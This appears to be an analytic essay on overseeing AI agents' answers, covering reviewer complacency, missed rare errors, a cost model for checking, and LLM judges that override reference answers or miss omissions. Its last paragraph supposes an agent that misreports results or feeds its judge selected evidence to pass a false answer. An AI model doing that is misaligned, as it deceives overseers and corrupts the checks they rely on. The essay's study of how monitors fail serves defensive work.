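In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people to complete programming tasks with a coding agent. Participants readily noticed faulty code when it visibly failed a check, but they often missed defects that passed the checks, and they remained highly confident. The experiment didn't vary the agent's overall accuracy, so it didn't test whether people are less careful with a more accurate agent. But one of 12 regular AI users interviewed earlier said, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless."

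Users can approve fewer of an agent's steps without overseeing it less. CFA UK's *Technology and Innovation Community* quotes an Anthropic study of its coding agent, in which new users let the agent act without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, although The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes that increase as small. They seem to have moved from approving every step to stepping in when something looked wrong, which works only if they can see the error.

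People who are still checking for errors are also more likely to miss them when they are rare. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026), people missed a larger share of targets when targets were rarer. In one study, they missed more than half when 10% of the items were targets, and combining more people's judgements didn't help. For example, if three reviewers each miss 55% of errors independently, a majority vote misses about 57%.

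These effects can cancel out an improvement in the model. The number of wrong answers that nobody catches is

queries × share wrong × share of errors missed

At 95% accuracy, if people catch half of the 500 daily errors, 250 get through. If accuracy rises to 97% but people catch only 10% of the 300 daily errors, 270 get through.

Checking less can also be a sensible choice. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, models a worker who chooses how long to check each draft by weighing the time it takes against the cost of a missed error. In one example, finding an error takes 5 minutes of checking on average, fixing it takes 10, and missing it costs 600 minutes of work later. Checking is then worthwhile only if the error rate is above

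5 / (600 − 10) ≈ 0.85%

Above that rate, the worker should check just long enough to reduce the share of errors that get through to 0.85%. Applied to 10,000 answers a day, the model gives:

| Accuracy | Wrong answers | Checking time per answer | Errors that get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 500 | 8.9 minutes | 85 |
| 99% | 100 | 0.8 minutes | 85 |
| 99.9% | 10 | None | 10 |

Raising accuracy from 95% to 99% saves a lot of checking time, but the same number of errors still get past review. A source that made errors twice as quick to find would halve the number missed, to about 42, because a reviewer could compare an answer with the official entry instead of reconstructing it. At 95% accuracy, checking every answer would still take almost 1,500 hours a day, so a company would have to reserve such thorough checks for answers where an error would be expensive.

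The calculation assumes that the worker knows the error rate. Lijo tested what happens when this assumption fails by having an AI reviewer check briefs containing nine financial figures each. When told that errors were ten times rarer than they were, the reviewer checked seven fewer figures per brief and let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when given the true rate. This shows why a reviewer needs the error rate for the actual task rather than a model's score on a public benchmark, though it isn't direct evidence about people.

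The way a company displays AI answers can help people check the ones that are wrong. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), people who saw no uncertainty information did not check wrong answers significantly more often than right ones. With one uncertainty display, people reported searching the internet for 51% of wrong answers and 40% of right ones. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) compares people who checked AI answers using passages from a document with people who used explanations written by a model. Both aids made checking faster than reading the full document, but the explanations made people rely more on the answers and notice fewer wrong ones. A data agent should therefore show the official definition, not only its own explanation of why the answer is right.

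### Using a source to check a model

A curated source also gives an overseer an independent reference. If an official count exists, ordinary software can compare it with the agent's number. For answers in prose, companies often give a second model the question and a reference answer, and have it judge whether the agent's answer is correct.

A judge can reject a reference that contradicts what the judge learned in training. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models as judges on questions from four public datasets. For each question, they prepared a second reference with a wrong answer and wrote one candidate answer to match each reference. Each judge graded both candidates against each reference. When the reference was wrong, the judge was supposed to accept the candidate that matched it and reject the true one.

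The drops were largest on science questions where the wrong reference came at random from other answers of the same type:

| Judge | Accuracy with the original reference | Accuracy with the wrong reference |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 96.0% | 36.2% |
| GPT-4o | 98.5% | 49.8% |
| Qwen-3-30B | 98.6% | 49.3% |
| Qwen-3-30B, reasoning version | 99.0% | 85.2% |
| GPT-5 | 97.6% | 95.3% |

Because half of the candidates matched the reference, random guessing would have scored 50%. Llama scored lower, mainly because judges often rejected answers that agreed with the reference.

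The judges' own beliefs appear to have caused the drop. It almost disappeared when Lee and colleagues used a judge's own wrong answer as the reference, and it was larger for famous people than for obscure ones. Telling GPT-4o more firmly to follow the reference reduced its drop on the science questions from 48.7 points to 34.1, but asking it to reason step by step increased the drop to 66.2.

Lee and colleagues conclude that this is a fundamental limitation that larger models don't remove. That is too strong for GPT-5, the best judge they tested, which never lost more than 2.8 points on any dataset. The reasoning version of Qwen also did much better than the ordinary version of the same size. Current frontier models probably follow references well in simple comparisons like these, but a company that uses a cheaper model as its judge shouldn't assume the same.

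The risk should be low for a private count, because the judge has little reason to expect a different number. Lee and colleagues also found smaller drops for facts that change quickly. The risk is greater if the agent and the judge learned the same outdated fact in training. The agent may report it, and the judge may accept it over a correct reference. The judge's overall accuracy could hide this failure. If an agent is right 95% of the time, a judge that approves every answer is also right 95% of the time. A company should test its judge on answers known to be wrong, including some that match common knowledge but contradict the company's definition.

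Judges can also overlook what an answer leaves out. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) reports that models checking AI-written clinical notes were poor at detecting omissions, and that none of five kinds of fix made detection good enough to use. In a study it cites, doctors reviewing AI-drafted messages caught only about a quarter to a third of planted errors, whether omissions or false statements. A missing fraud filter is also an omission, so the judge should probably receive a list of required filters and check the query for each one.

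A judge that always follows the reference will also enforce the reference's mistakes. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) describes a review of 99 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a difficult benchmark. The reviewers found that 16 reference answers were incorrect or physically impossible. A judge should therefore grade against the reference but report any doubts about it separately, so the entry's owner can investigate.

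Giving the judge its own access to the source matters most if the agent might misreport what it knows. An agent that chooses which table or passage the judge sees could select evidence that supports a false answer. If the judge fetches the official count itself, it can catch an agent that reports 1,312,000 users instead of 840,000, whatever the agent's reason. But it can't use that count to check the agent's explanation of why the number changed, or any other claim that the source doesn't cover.
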